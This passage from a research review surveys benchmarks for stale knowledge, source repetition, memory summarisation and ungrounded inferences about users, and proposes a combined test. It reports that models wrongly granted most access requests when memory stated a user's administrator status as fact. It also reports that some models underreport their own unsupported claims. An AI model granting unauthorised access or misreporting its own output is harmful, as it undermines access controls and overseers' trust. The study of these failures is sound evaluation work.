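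Repetition can also outweigh the quality of a source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two tables about an invented person, place or product that disagreed on one detail. When one table came from a government agency and the other from a social media user, the models generally favoured the agency. The researchers then strengthened the social media side in three ways and measured how far the probabilities of the two answers shifted:

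| Change on the social media side | Average shift |
|---|---|
| The same user's table appears twice | 30 points |
| Two users each have their own copy of the table | 34 points |
| A single table names two users | 6 points |

Repeating the text therefore affected the models far more than attributing it to a second person. With two copies in the prompt, all 13 models came to favour the social media answer, even when both copies named the same user. Telling the models to ignore simple repetition weakened the effect but usually didn't restore their preference for the agency. Training Gemma 3 4B further to give the same answer with and without repetition worked better and, combined with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect by about 79%.

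These models are at least a year old, and they had to answer without reasoning first, so the result may not apply to models like Opus 5.5. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) found a similar effect in six public models. Splitting the same content into more records increased its influence by 10 to 33 percentage points, and wrongly merging separate records reduced their influence by 9 to 32 points.

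In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) included larger commercial models. They wrote 500 scenarios in which sources disagree and varied three things: each source's track record, the quality of its current evidence, and whether the reports rested on independent evidence. Independence shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55. Evidence quality shifted those two models' choices by only 9 points each, and no model's by more than 15. But the lower-quality evidence lacked only part of the label identifying what it was about, which is a fairly subtle flaw.

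Independence shifted GPT-6 Sol's choices by 0.7 points. In a related test, the same model always changed sides when the researchers swapped the two sources' track records, so it may have relied so heavily on track record that nothing else could change its choice. Independence may still have affected its confidence. A model makes the same choice whether it is 60% or 95% sure, so testing for trust inflation requires asking the model for its probability.

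Agreement between models can also be a form of repetition. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that three agents sharing a model family, a document collection or a tool may provide much less independent information than their three messages suggest. A user who sees three agents agree should therefore not count them as three independent sources.

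### Summaries that leave out the doubt

*Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026) describes how agents with long-term memory can create the repetition themselves by saving paraphrases of the memories they retrieve. In one example, paraphrases of an old recommendation for keto bars accumulated until they crowded out a correction and changed the agent's choice, although the user had asked for frozen vegetables.

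A summary can also make a claim look better supported by leaving out a word like "probably". In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested mem0 and LangMem, two products that turn conversations into stored facts. Both turned every tentative remark that a user named Alice had become an administrator into a flat statement. A system that stored the conversation word for word never did so.

Kwon then gave such statements to five models that decided whether to grant access requests from Alice, who had only a viewer's rights. When the memory described her as an administrator without qualification, every model wrongly granted 81% of the requests. When it included the word "probably", the two Claude models granted none, Llama 3.1 70B granted 24%, and GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 72B granted 40%.

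Kwon concludes that the models respond to how confident the wording is, not to the source. That is mostly right, but attributing the claim with "a user states" reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's rate from 81% to 47%. The scenarios were also few and artificial, and the models had no other information about Alice's rights. When Kwon added an official directory that listed her as a viewer, all three models tested made the right decisions.

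*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo et al., 2026) studies a related loss of information on a larger scale. Its benchmark, AuthMem-Bench, varies who made a claim rather than how tentatively they made it. In each of 350 pairs of conversations, a claim such as "the user lives in Seattle" comes from the user in one version and from a source that cannot speak for the user in the other. The memory should preserve that difference, because only the user's own statement authorises the agent to update their profile.

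The researchers tested seven ways of writing memories with each of seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some claims from other sources were stored with more authority than they deserved. The remaining combination stored none of these claims. On average, the systems gave 17.8% of the claims too much authority, preserved the limits on 8.2% and omitted the rest, so about two-thirds of the claims they kept gained authority. GPT-5.5 gave too much authority to the smallest share of claims, 5.2%, but it kept only 11.2% of them, so nearly half of those it kept gained authority.

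How often claims gained authority depended heavily on the instructions about what to save. When Zhan and colleagues required the models to keep the claim, it gained authority in 55.8% of cases. When they also told the models to preserve the speaker, any uncertainty and whether the user had endorsed the claim, the rate fell to 9.9%, and the models kept nearly as many claims. In a test of the whole process, storing a source label with each memory reduced unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero without reducing the success rate on legitimate tasks.

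Authority is different from reliability, though. A friend may be correct that the user lives in Seattle but still not be allowed to change the user's profile. AuthMem-Bench therefore measures whether a memory preserves its source, which an agent needs to judge how well the memory is supported, but it doesn't measure confidence in the claim.

*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which is less closely related to trust inflation, tests whether an agent defers to beliefs and preferences that a user expressed in the past. In a preliminary experiment, placing a memory that pointed to a wrong answer before a factual question lowered DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy from 56.1% to 40.2%. The experiment shows that one weak memory can change an answer, but it doesn't test whether repeating or summarising that memory makes it more persuasive.

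### Unsupported guesses about users

Models also make unsupported claims about users. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) introduced MirageBench, which gives a model three facts about an invented user and a personal task, such as suggesting a gift or describing the user's apartment. The benchmark has 150 users and six tasks. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged whether each claim about the user restated the facts, was a reasonable inference from them, relied on a stereotype or had no basis.

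For the 12 models tested, 35% to 49% of claims fell into the two unsupported categories. Much of this is due to the tasks. The share was 27% for gifts but 58% for apartments, and describing an apartment from three unrelated facts requires making things up. When the researchers asked only what could be inferred about the user, the judge found just 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences incorrect. The models therefore seem able to stay close to the evidence when the task calls for it, and an invented detail in a requested description doesn't show that a model is confident in that detail.

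The models also checked their own answers for unsupported claims. Models that reported fewer tended to have more according to the judge, with a rank correlation of −0.60. Qwen3 8B reported 13% and the judge found 49%, while Kimi K2.5 reported 58% and the judge found 43%. With only 12 models, the 95% interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so the true correlation could be close to zero. The result also depends heavily on two small or older models, Qwen3 8B and GPT-4o mini, and the correlation weakens to −0.33 without them, as calculated here from the published rates. Self-reports were more useful for comparing answers from the same model, where they identified those with more unsupported claims at an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.83.

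A separate pilot followed only two invented users over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's notes grew from an average of about 19 inferred attributes after the first round to 125 after the last. Sun and colleagues found no case in which a model withdrew an inference because the user later contradicted it. GPT-5.5 kept "urban professional lifestyle" in its notes even after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. Some growth was reasonable, because the models were instructed to retain earlier attributes and users revealed more about themselves as they talked. The pilot counted attributes but did not measure how confident the models were in them. It therefore shows that guesses can persist through a long conversation, but not that a model becomes more certain of a guess each time it rereads it.

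## What the benchmarks share, where they differ and what a complete test would need

Each test in the table covers part of what Gilda and Gilda called for. The last column lists one of the newest models in each study.

| Test | Ability | Source of the right answer | What the model must do | Main controls | Recent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinDendro | Knowing where its knowledge ends | Economic data, share prices and interest-rate decisions | Pick a value and claim to know it or not | Drops facts that last month's value gives away | Qwen3.5 9B |
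| LLMLagBench | Recalling events up to its cutoff | Dated news | Answer or admit ignorance | Counts refusals separately | gpt-oss-120b |
| EverGreenQA | Knowing which answers change | Linguists' labels | Label the question | Includes permanent questions | GPT-4.1 |
| EvolveBench | Knowing what was true when | Wikidata | Answer, or reply "Unknown" | Passages about the wrong time | Phi-4 |
| evolveQA | Recalling the newest value it learnt | Product notices and outbreak reports | Answer | Unchanged facts from the same sources | GPT-5-mini |
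| Elbadry and colleagues | Internal signs of change | Wikidata | Answer, while a probe reads its hidden states | Only years after the cutoff | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| HoH | Noticing outdated documents | Wikipedia edits | Answer or reply "Unsure" | Irrelevant passages | GPT-4o |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Noticing outdated documents | Official reversals | Answer | Only questions it gets right unaided | GPT-5.5 |
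| TicToc | Noticing expired tool results | Human votes | Answer or call the tool again | Same conversation, three time gaps | o4-mini |
| STALE | Noticing expired memories | Written scenarios | Answer, correct a false premise, act | Unrelated conversations as filler | GPT-5.4 |
| ConfidenceBench | Calibration | Private answer key | Answer and state a confidence | Unknowable questions | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
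| Shao and colleagues | Resisting trust inflation | Exact calculation | State a probability | Copied and independent reports | GPT-6.1 Sol |

Seven of the twelve benchmarks take their answers from dated records. A record shows what was true on a given day, but not what a model should do when it cannot know whether something has changed. EverGreenQA and TicToc come closer to addressing that question by using human judgments, which makes some of their labels debatable.

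The tests differ most in what they let the model do. Only ConfidenceBench and the test by Shao and colleagues require a probability, and only TicToc scores the decision to check again. None of the twelve both lets a model choose freely between answering, warning and checking and scores that choice. The tests also measure different abilities. In a comparison of related benchmarks, Qian and colleagues credit LLMLagBench with measuring a cutoff but not with testing what models claim to know, and they give EvolveBench only partial credit for testing such claims.

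The models, question formats and scoring rules differ from row to row, so comparing rows in the table doesn't establish that, for example, memories are harder than documents. The newest models also appear mostly in the narrower tests, such as the puzzles by Shao and colleagues, where the prompt gives every probability.

### A separate answer key for each model

Suppose a central bank got a new governor in September 2025, and two models name the old one. The first model's knowledge ends in April 2025, so its answer is stale, and it could at most warn that the answer may be out of date. The second model's training ran into 2026, so it has failed to recall information that was probably in its training data.

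Those dates are realistic. In FinCutBench, Li and colleagues measured a cutoff of April 2025 for Qwen3.5 397B, more than a year before GPT-6 Astra's. Qwen3.5 122B came out eight days after the 397B model, but its measured cutoff was December 2025. The December date is uncertain, since the middle 90% of estimates from resampled questions ran from February 2025 to January 2026. Measured cutoffs also vary by subject. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy reached its floor in March 2026 for market movements, June for industries and supply chains, and August for economic and policy facts.

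A complete test should store each fact as a list of values with start and end dates, and derive each model's answer key from a cutoff measured on the same subject. Changes in the months where the cutoff is uncertain are best left out, because nobody can tell which error the model made. For Qwen3.5 122B that would remove almost a year of changes, so the pool of facts has to be much larger than the set used to test any one model. The test also has to include questions about an earlier date to check that the model ever knew the old value, because if it didn't, a wrong answer has nothing to do with ageing.

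### Renewing the answer key

*When Benchmarks Age* measured what happens when nobody updates a benchmark's answer key. It used five question sets released between 2017 and 2023: TriviaQA, BoolQ, Natural Questions, TruthfulQA and SelfAware. SelfAware's key, for example, still named China as the most populous country, although India has overtaken it. The researchers used a language model to pick out questions whose answers could change, searched the web in July 2025 for current answers, and put the questions to eight models from 2023 and 2024.

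Write *y* for the answer in the key, *y*\* for the current answer and *ŷ* for the model's answer. The three measures, each calculated over the changeable questions only, are

$$\text{drift}=P(y\neq y^*)$$

$$\text{misleading rate}=P(\hat y=y^*\ \text{and}\ \hat y\neq y)$$

$$\text{alignment gap}=P(\hat y=y^*)-P(\hat y=y)$$

Drift is the share of the answer key that is out of date. The misleading rate is how often a model gives the current answer and loses the point for it. The alignment gap is positive if the model's answers match current facts more often than they match the key.

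The reported drift ranged from 24.2% for Natural Questions to 63.8% for BoolQ. The misleading rate ranged from 7.6% to 24.1%, and the gap was positive in 70% of the combinations of model and question set. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, got 37.0% of the changeable questions in Natural Questions right by current facts but only 23.9% by the old key.

Both of those drift figures must be wrong, because they contradict the paper's other results. On BoolQ, GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to 77.8% of the questions. Subtracting the misleading rate of 17.1% leaves 60.7% where its answer matched both the current answer and the key, so at most 39.3% of the key can be out of date. The same kind of calculation puts drift on Natural Questions at 35% or more. Each published figure is identical to Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy on current facts for that question set, so both are probably copying errors. The misleading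 rates, which matter more for evaluating models, don't depend on them.

One reviewer of *When Benchmarks Age* objected that outdated answers are a small problem for a benchmark as a whole. According to the calculation in the published reviews, they make up 0.8% of TriviaQA and 7.2% of TruthfulQA, because most questions in these sets have permanent answers. The objection is fair for general accuracy scores, but it doesn't apply to tests for stale knowledge, which consist largely of questions whose answers can change.

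BoolQ pairs each yes-or-no question with a supporting passage, so the researchers could also test the effect of outdated passages by asking the questions with and without them. Including the passage lowered the alignment gap for seven of the eight models, and GPT-4o-mini's went from +4.4 points to −14.9. The old text evidently made the models more likely to give old answers, as in HoH. But BoolQ is a reading test, in which models are normally supposed to follow the passage, and the prompts gave no dates. Some of the apparent changes may also be search errors, in which case the passage moved the model towards the correct answer.

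The search step is the weak point. People checked 105 retrieved answers and judged 89.5% accurate, though their agreement was only moderate. If one retrieved answer in ten is wrong, some unchanged facts will look changed. The prompt for judging whether evidence was sufficient also allowed information that was "not the most recent" and listed age as a reason for rejection only for information more than a decade old, which is far too tolerant for a test of whether facts are current.

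Newer question sets also contain outdated answers. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected 144 questions on fast-changing facts from three recent sets in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*. They found that 76% of the annotation errors came from answers that had changed since they were recorded.

Writing new questions is cheap. *OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) automates the whole process for news. Its program collects articles from the past 24 hours, and GPT-4.1 drafts multiple-choice questions from them, then discards any that are ambiguous or refer to "the article". The program gives each set a signature recording the model, settings, date and a unique code, so that researchers can cite the exact version they used. A run on March 22, 2025 produced 2,350 questions for $4.21. Human checkers found 92% of a sample of 200 questions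 clear enough, and all 100 of the answers they checked matched the source article.

OKBench would keep a measured cutoff up to date, but it doesn't produce the items that a test of stale knowledge needs. It records no former answers, so it can't separate stale answers from fabricated ones. It also treats questions about older facts as flawed. Its human checkers rejected a question about when the boxer George Foreman was born because the answer was not news. Finally, its answers only have to match an article, which may itself be wrong.

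For changing facts, the maintainers would have to keep the question and re-check the answer. The search in *When Benchmarks Age* cost $49.53 for 798 questions, about six cents each, according to the reply to the reviewer. At that price, maintainers could run searches monthly and spend most of their budget on people to confirm the apparent changes.

### Old facts that still hold

A test made up only of facts that have changed rewards a model that flags every fact as possibly outdated. Balanced accuracy, which FinDendro and TicToc use, averages the share of changed facts a model flags and the share of unchanged facts it leaves alone. If 20 of 100 facts have changed, a model that flags all 100 scores 50%, because it flags every changed fact but leaves none of the unchanged ones alone.

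| What the model flags | Changed facts flagged | Unchanged facts left alone | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 80% | 0.50 |
| Everything | 20 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 20% | 0.50 |
| 25 facts, of which 15 have changed | 15 of 20 | 70 of 80 | 85% | 0.81 |
| All 40 facts of a changeable kind | 20 of 20 | 60 of 80 | 80% | 0.88 |

A model that never warns of a change scores nearly as high on plain accuracy as one that catches three-quarters of the changes. On balanced accuracy, always warning and never warning both score 0.50, the same as guessing.

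The last row illustrates a less obvious problem. All 20 changes fall among 40 facts of a changeable kind, such as who holds an office, and the other 60 facts are permanent. A program that only recognises the kind of question then gets the best score, without any information about which office holders have left. If the test contained only those 40 facts, the same program would flag all of them and score 0.50. The unchanged facts therefore need to include ministers who stayed in office as well as boiling points. They should also be as far from the model's cutoff as the changed facts, or the model could succeed by using the date alone, a weakness of the study by Elbadry and colleagues.

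With such matched facts and no documents, even an ideal model would often fail to tell which facts had changed, because no text from 2024 reveals a surprise resignation in 2025. It would be fairer to ask the model for the probability that each answer has changed, and to use yes-or-no flags only for items where it has evidence to judge.

Documents need a similar control. Hu and colleagues examined HoH and another dataset, LongSeal, and found that nearly all the misleading documents were older than the correct one, so always choosing the newest was enough to find the answer. The rule works even better on StaleBench, where every fact has changed. Murshed found that returning the most recent statement with the right name put the current statement first for 99.6% of questions, compared with 97.9% for a memory system that had exact information about which statements described the same fact. A complete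 test needs newer documents that aren't updates, such as a 2026 page about a US record when the question is about the world record.

A test's wording can also reveal which statement is out of date. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, recommends using old and new statements that differ only in the value that changed, with no label such as "deprecated". Removing such a label from an earlier test lowered the accuracy of ordinary retrieval systems by up to 14 percentage points. Yadav was promoting a memory system that doesn't depend on labels, but the precaution is sensible for any test of this kind.

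### One score or three?

Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that two well-supported findings don't automatically support a conclusion that needs both. This is a reason to be wary of using a single number for awareness of time, stale evidence and trust inflation, even though one would be convenient.

In one invented example, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in drafts from a legal research tool. Both findings can be true even if one in five finished memos omits a controlling case, because neither study measured omissions.

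Reynolds doesn't discuss stale knowledge, but the same argument applies. Suppose a model recognises 90% of changeable questions on one benchmark and 90% of outdated documents on another, and a task requires both. If the two scores came from the same tasks, the model would do both on between 80% and 90% of them. If they came from different tasks, the scores would put no limit on how often it does both, because it might be good with medical guidelines and poor with tax rules.

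A model may also recognise a problem without acting on it. In the experiments by Ahmed and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 7B often followed old medical advice when told to, even where it had labelled that advice "uncertain". Testing recognition and answering separately would not have shown how the two relate.

Averaging can also hide a serious weakness. A model with scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.20 has the same mean as one with 0.70 on all three, but the two are hardly interchangeable if the 0.20 is for spotting outdated treatment guidelines. Reynolds asks whether a point on one component is worth the same as a point on another, and whether strength in one may make up for weakness in another. Here the answer to both seems to be no. Using the lowest score instead could just pick out the test with the harshest scale, as happened when Gilda and Gilda re-ranked HELM.

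If scores on the three tests rose and fell together across many models, a single combined score would be enough for a rough ranking. No published study appears to have checked this, and the correlation might not last. Reynolds cites a preliminary analysis of four benchmarks in which one common factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and 2024, but only 64% once reasoning models arrived. Reporting three separate scores and adding a test of the whole task would be safer than relying on a single number.

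### Knowing or checking

A model with search could avoid many stale answers by looking everything up, even if it had no awareness of time. Whether that should count as success depends partly on the resources each search uses.

Suppose the model in the 100-fact example originally knew every answer, and a search gives the right one 96% of the time. With a penalty of 3 points per error, searching every time scores 96 − 3 × 4 = 84 points. A model that searches only for the 25 facts it flagged gets 24 of those right and 70 of the other 75, which scores 94 − 3 × 6 = 76 points. Because it makes 75 fewer searches, selective searching scores higher only if more than about 0.11 points are deducted per search. For a chatbot with fast, cheap search, looking everything up may well be the better policy.

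That calculation assumes the model knows what to look up, which the senator request in *BlindToChange* shows it may not. It also assumes the model makes good use of what it finds. On the 144 questions from Hu and colleagues, search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 48.6% to 70.1%. The researchers re-ran failed questions from the two best systems, first with only the documents that contained the answer and then with the other search results added. Handling the evidence was a bigger problem than finding it, mostly because conflicting documents misled the models.

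In a controlled version, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini had to answer from fixed sets of documents:

| Documents in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only those that contain the answer | 70.8% |
| Outdated pages added | 64.6% |
| Outdated pages and pages on a slightly different question added | 55.6% |
| False and republished pages also added, web addresses visible | 43.1% |
| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

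The drop from outdated pages alone is only nine questions, so its size is uncertain. The later drops are much larger. A benchmark that used only outdated pages to mislead models would make checking look safer than it is.

The score should also depend on the final answer, not on the search results. Murshed compared memory systems in pairs, first by whether they ranked the current statement first and then by whether a model answered correctly from their results. The two methods gave different winners in 13 of 42 comparisons.

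Letting a model decline to answer can also hide its stale beliefs. In Yadav's test on software settings that had changed, a model with ordinary retrieval gave the old value 5% of the time when it could decline and 35% when it had to answer. Declining may be the right response, but a developer who wants to know what the model would otherwise have answered also needs a version of the test that requires an answer.

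*Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (2026) evaluates an agent's decision when the agent carries it out instead of when the agent makes it. An agent that checks a hotel's availability on Monday should check again before booking on Friday.

Models are best tested separately with search off and with search on. The first test measures whether the model recognises that the answer may have changed, while the second measures whether the user gets a current answer and what resources that takes. A model that does well only with search on is fine for many products but a poor choice for a device with no connection.

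### A specification for a combined benchmark

The following proposed test combines these requirements, and its quantities are starting points. It draws on about 2,000 dated facts about offices, laws, medical guidance, software and company policies. Each fact has its full history of values, with a source for every change. For each model, the organisers first measure its knowledge cutoff in each subject and then select items for the test's four parts.

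| Part | Items | Controls | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of time | 600 questions without search: 200 changed facts, 200 unchanged ones of the same kinds, 200 permanent ones | Equal distance from the cutoff; a check that the model knew the old value | Brier score for the stated probability of change, and AUROC within each kind |
| Stale evidence | 200 sets of four documents, tool results or memories: outdated, current, old but still true, and newer but on another question | Each item with its date shown and hidden | Balanced accuracy of warnings, and accuracy of answers |
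| Trust inflation | 100 questions in four versions: one weak report, three copies of it, three independent reports, one strong report | Same conclusion and similar length in each version | Distance between stated and justified probability |
| Whole task | 300 everyday requests that don't mention change, half of them affected by one | Each request with search off and on | Points for the final answer, less the price of searches |

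This comes to 3,200 prompts. Another 200, in which the organisers falsify a document's date, bring the total to 3,400. These 200 prompts should not count towards the main score, because it is reasonable for a model to trust a plausible date. They would measure how much the model relies on dates instead of content.

The whole-task score has to make a useful warning worth more than silence and a routine one worth less than a plain right answer. One rule that does this is:

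- A right answer earns 1 point, or half a point if it carries an unnecessary warning.
- A stale answer loses 3 points, or none if the model warns that this particular fact may have changed.
- A fabricated answer loses 3 points with or without a warning.
- Declining earns 0.

If the only risk is that an answer has gone out of date, a warning raises the model's expected score whenever the model is less than about 86% sure of the answer. In the example of 100 facts, with search off, a model scores 20 points if it flags nothing, 40 if it flags everything and 60 if it flags only the 25 facts. The organisers should state in the prompt what the penalty is and how much each search reduces the score, and repeat the test at other values. They should also have people check a sample of the grading, since automatic graders can be too strict, as STALE's was.

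The test would be updated monthly. FinCutBench already does this, preparing each month's questions in the middle or later part of the following month. A program would search for the current value of every fact in the pool. A person would confirm each apparent change from an official source and check a random sample of seemingly unchanged facts, because the search can also miss changes. Each release would carry a signature like OKBench's, and part of the set would stay private to limit leaks into training data. A new model needs new responses and a new cutoff measurement, but the items, histories and grading rules can stay the same. Reynolds makes the same point about evaluation in general, that an update requires rechecking only the claims that depend on what changed.

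At six cents a search, checking 2,000 facts would cost about $125 a month. Human review would take about 27 hours if 60 facts seemed to have changed, the random sample added another 100, and each took ten minutes. Running the models would cost more. Hu and colleagues left the largest models out of their controlled test because including them could have cost nearly $900 per model. That test had only 144 questions, but it used many long documents. Three runs of the combined benchmark would require about 10,000 responses per model, so most of the documents would have to be short to limit the cost.

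The part on trust inflation would be the hardest to build. The organisers can calculate the justified probability exactly for invented reports, but with real medical papers someone has to trace which ones share a trial, and experts may still disagree about how much confidence the evidence supports. Scoring only the direction in which confidence changes would be more defensible for real papers. Confidence should stay level when a second paper repeats a result from the same trial, and rise when an independent trial of similar quality agrees.
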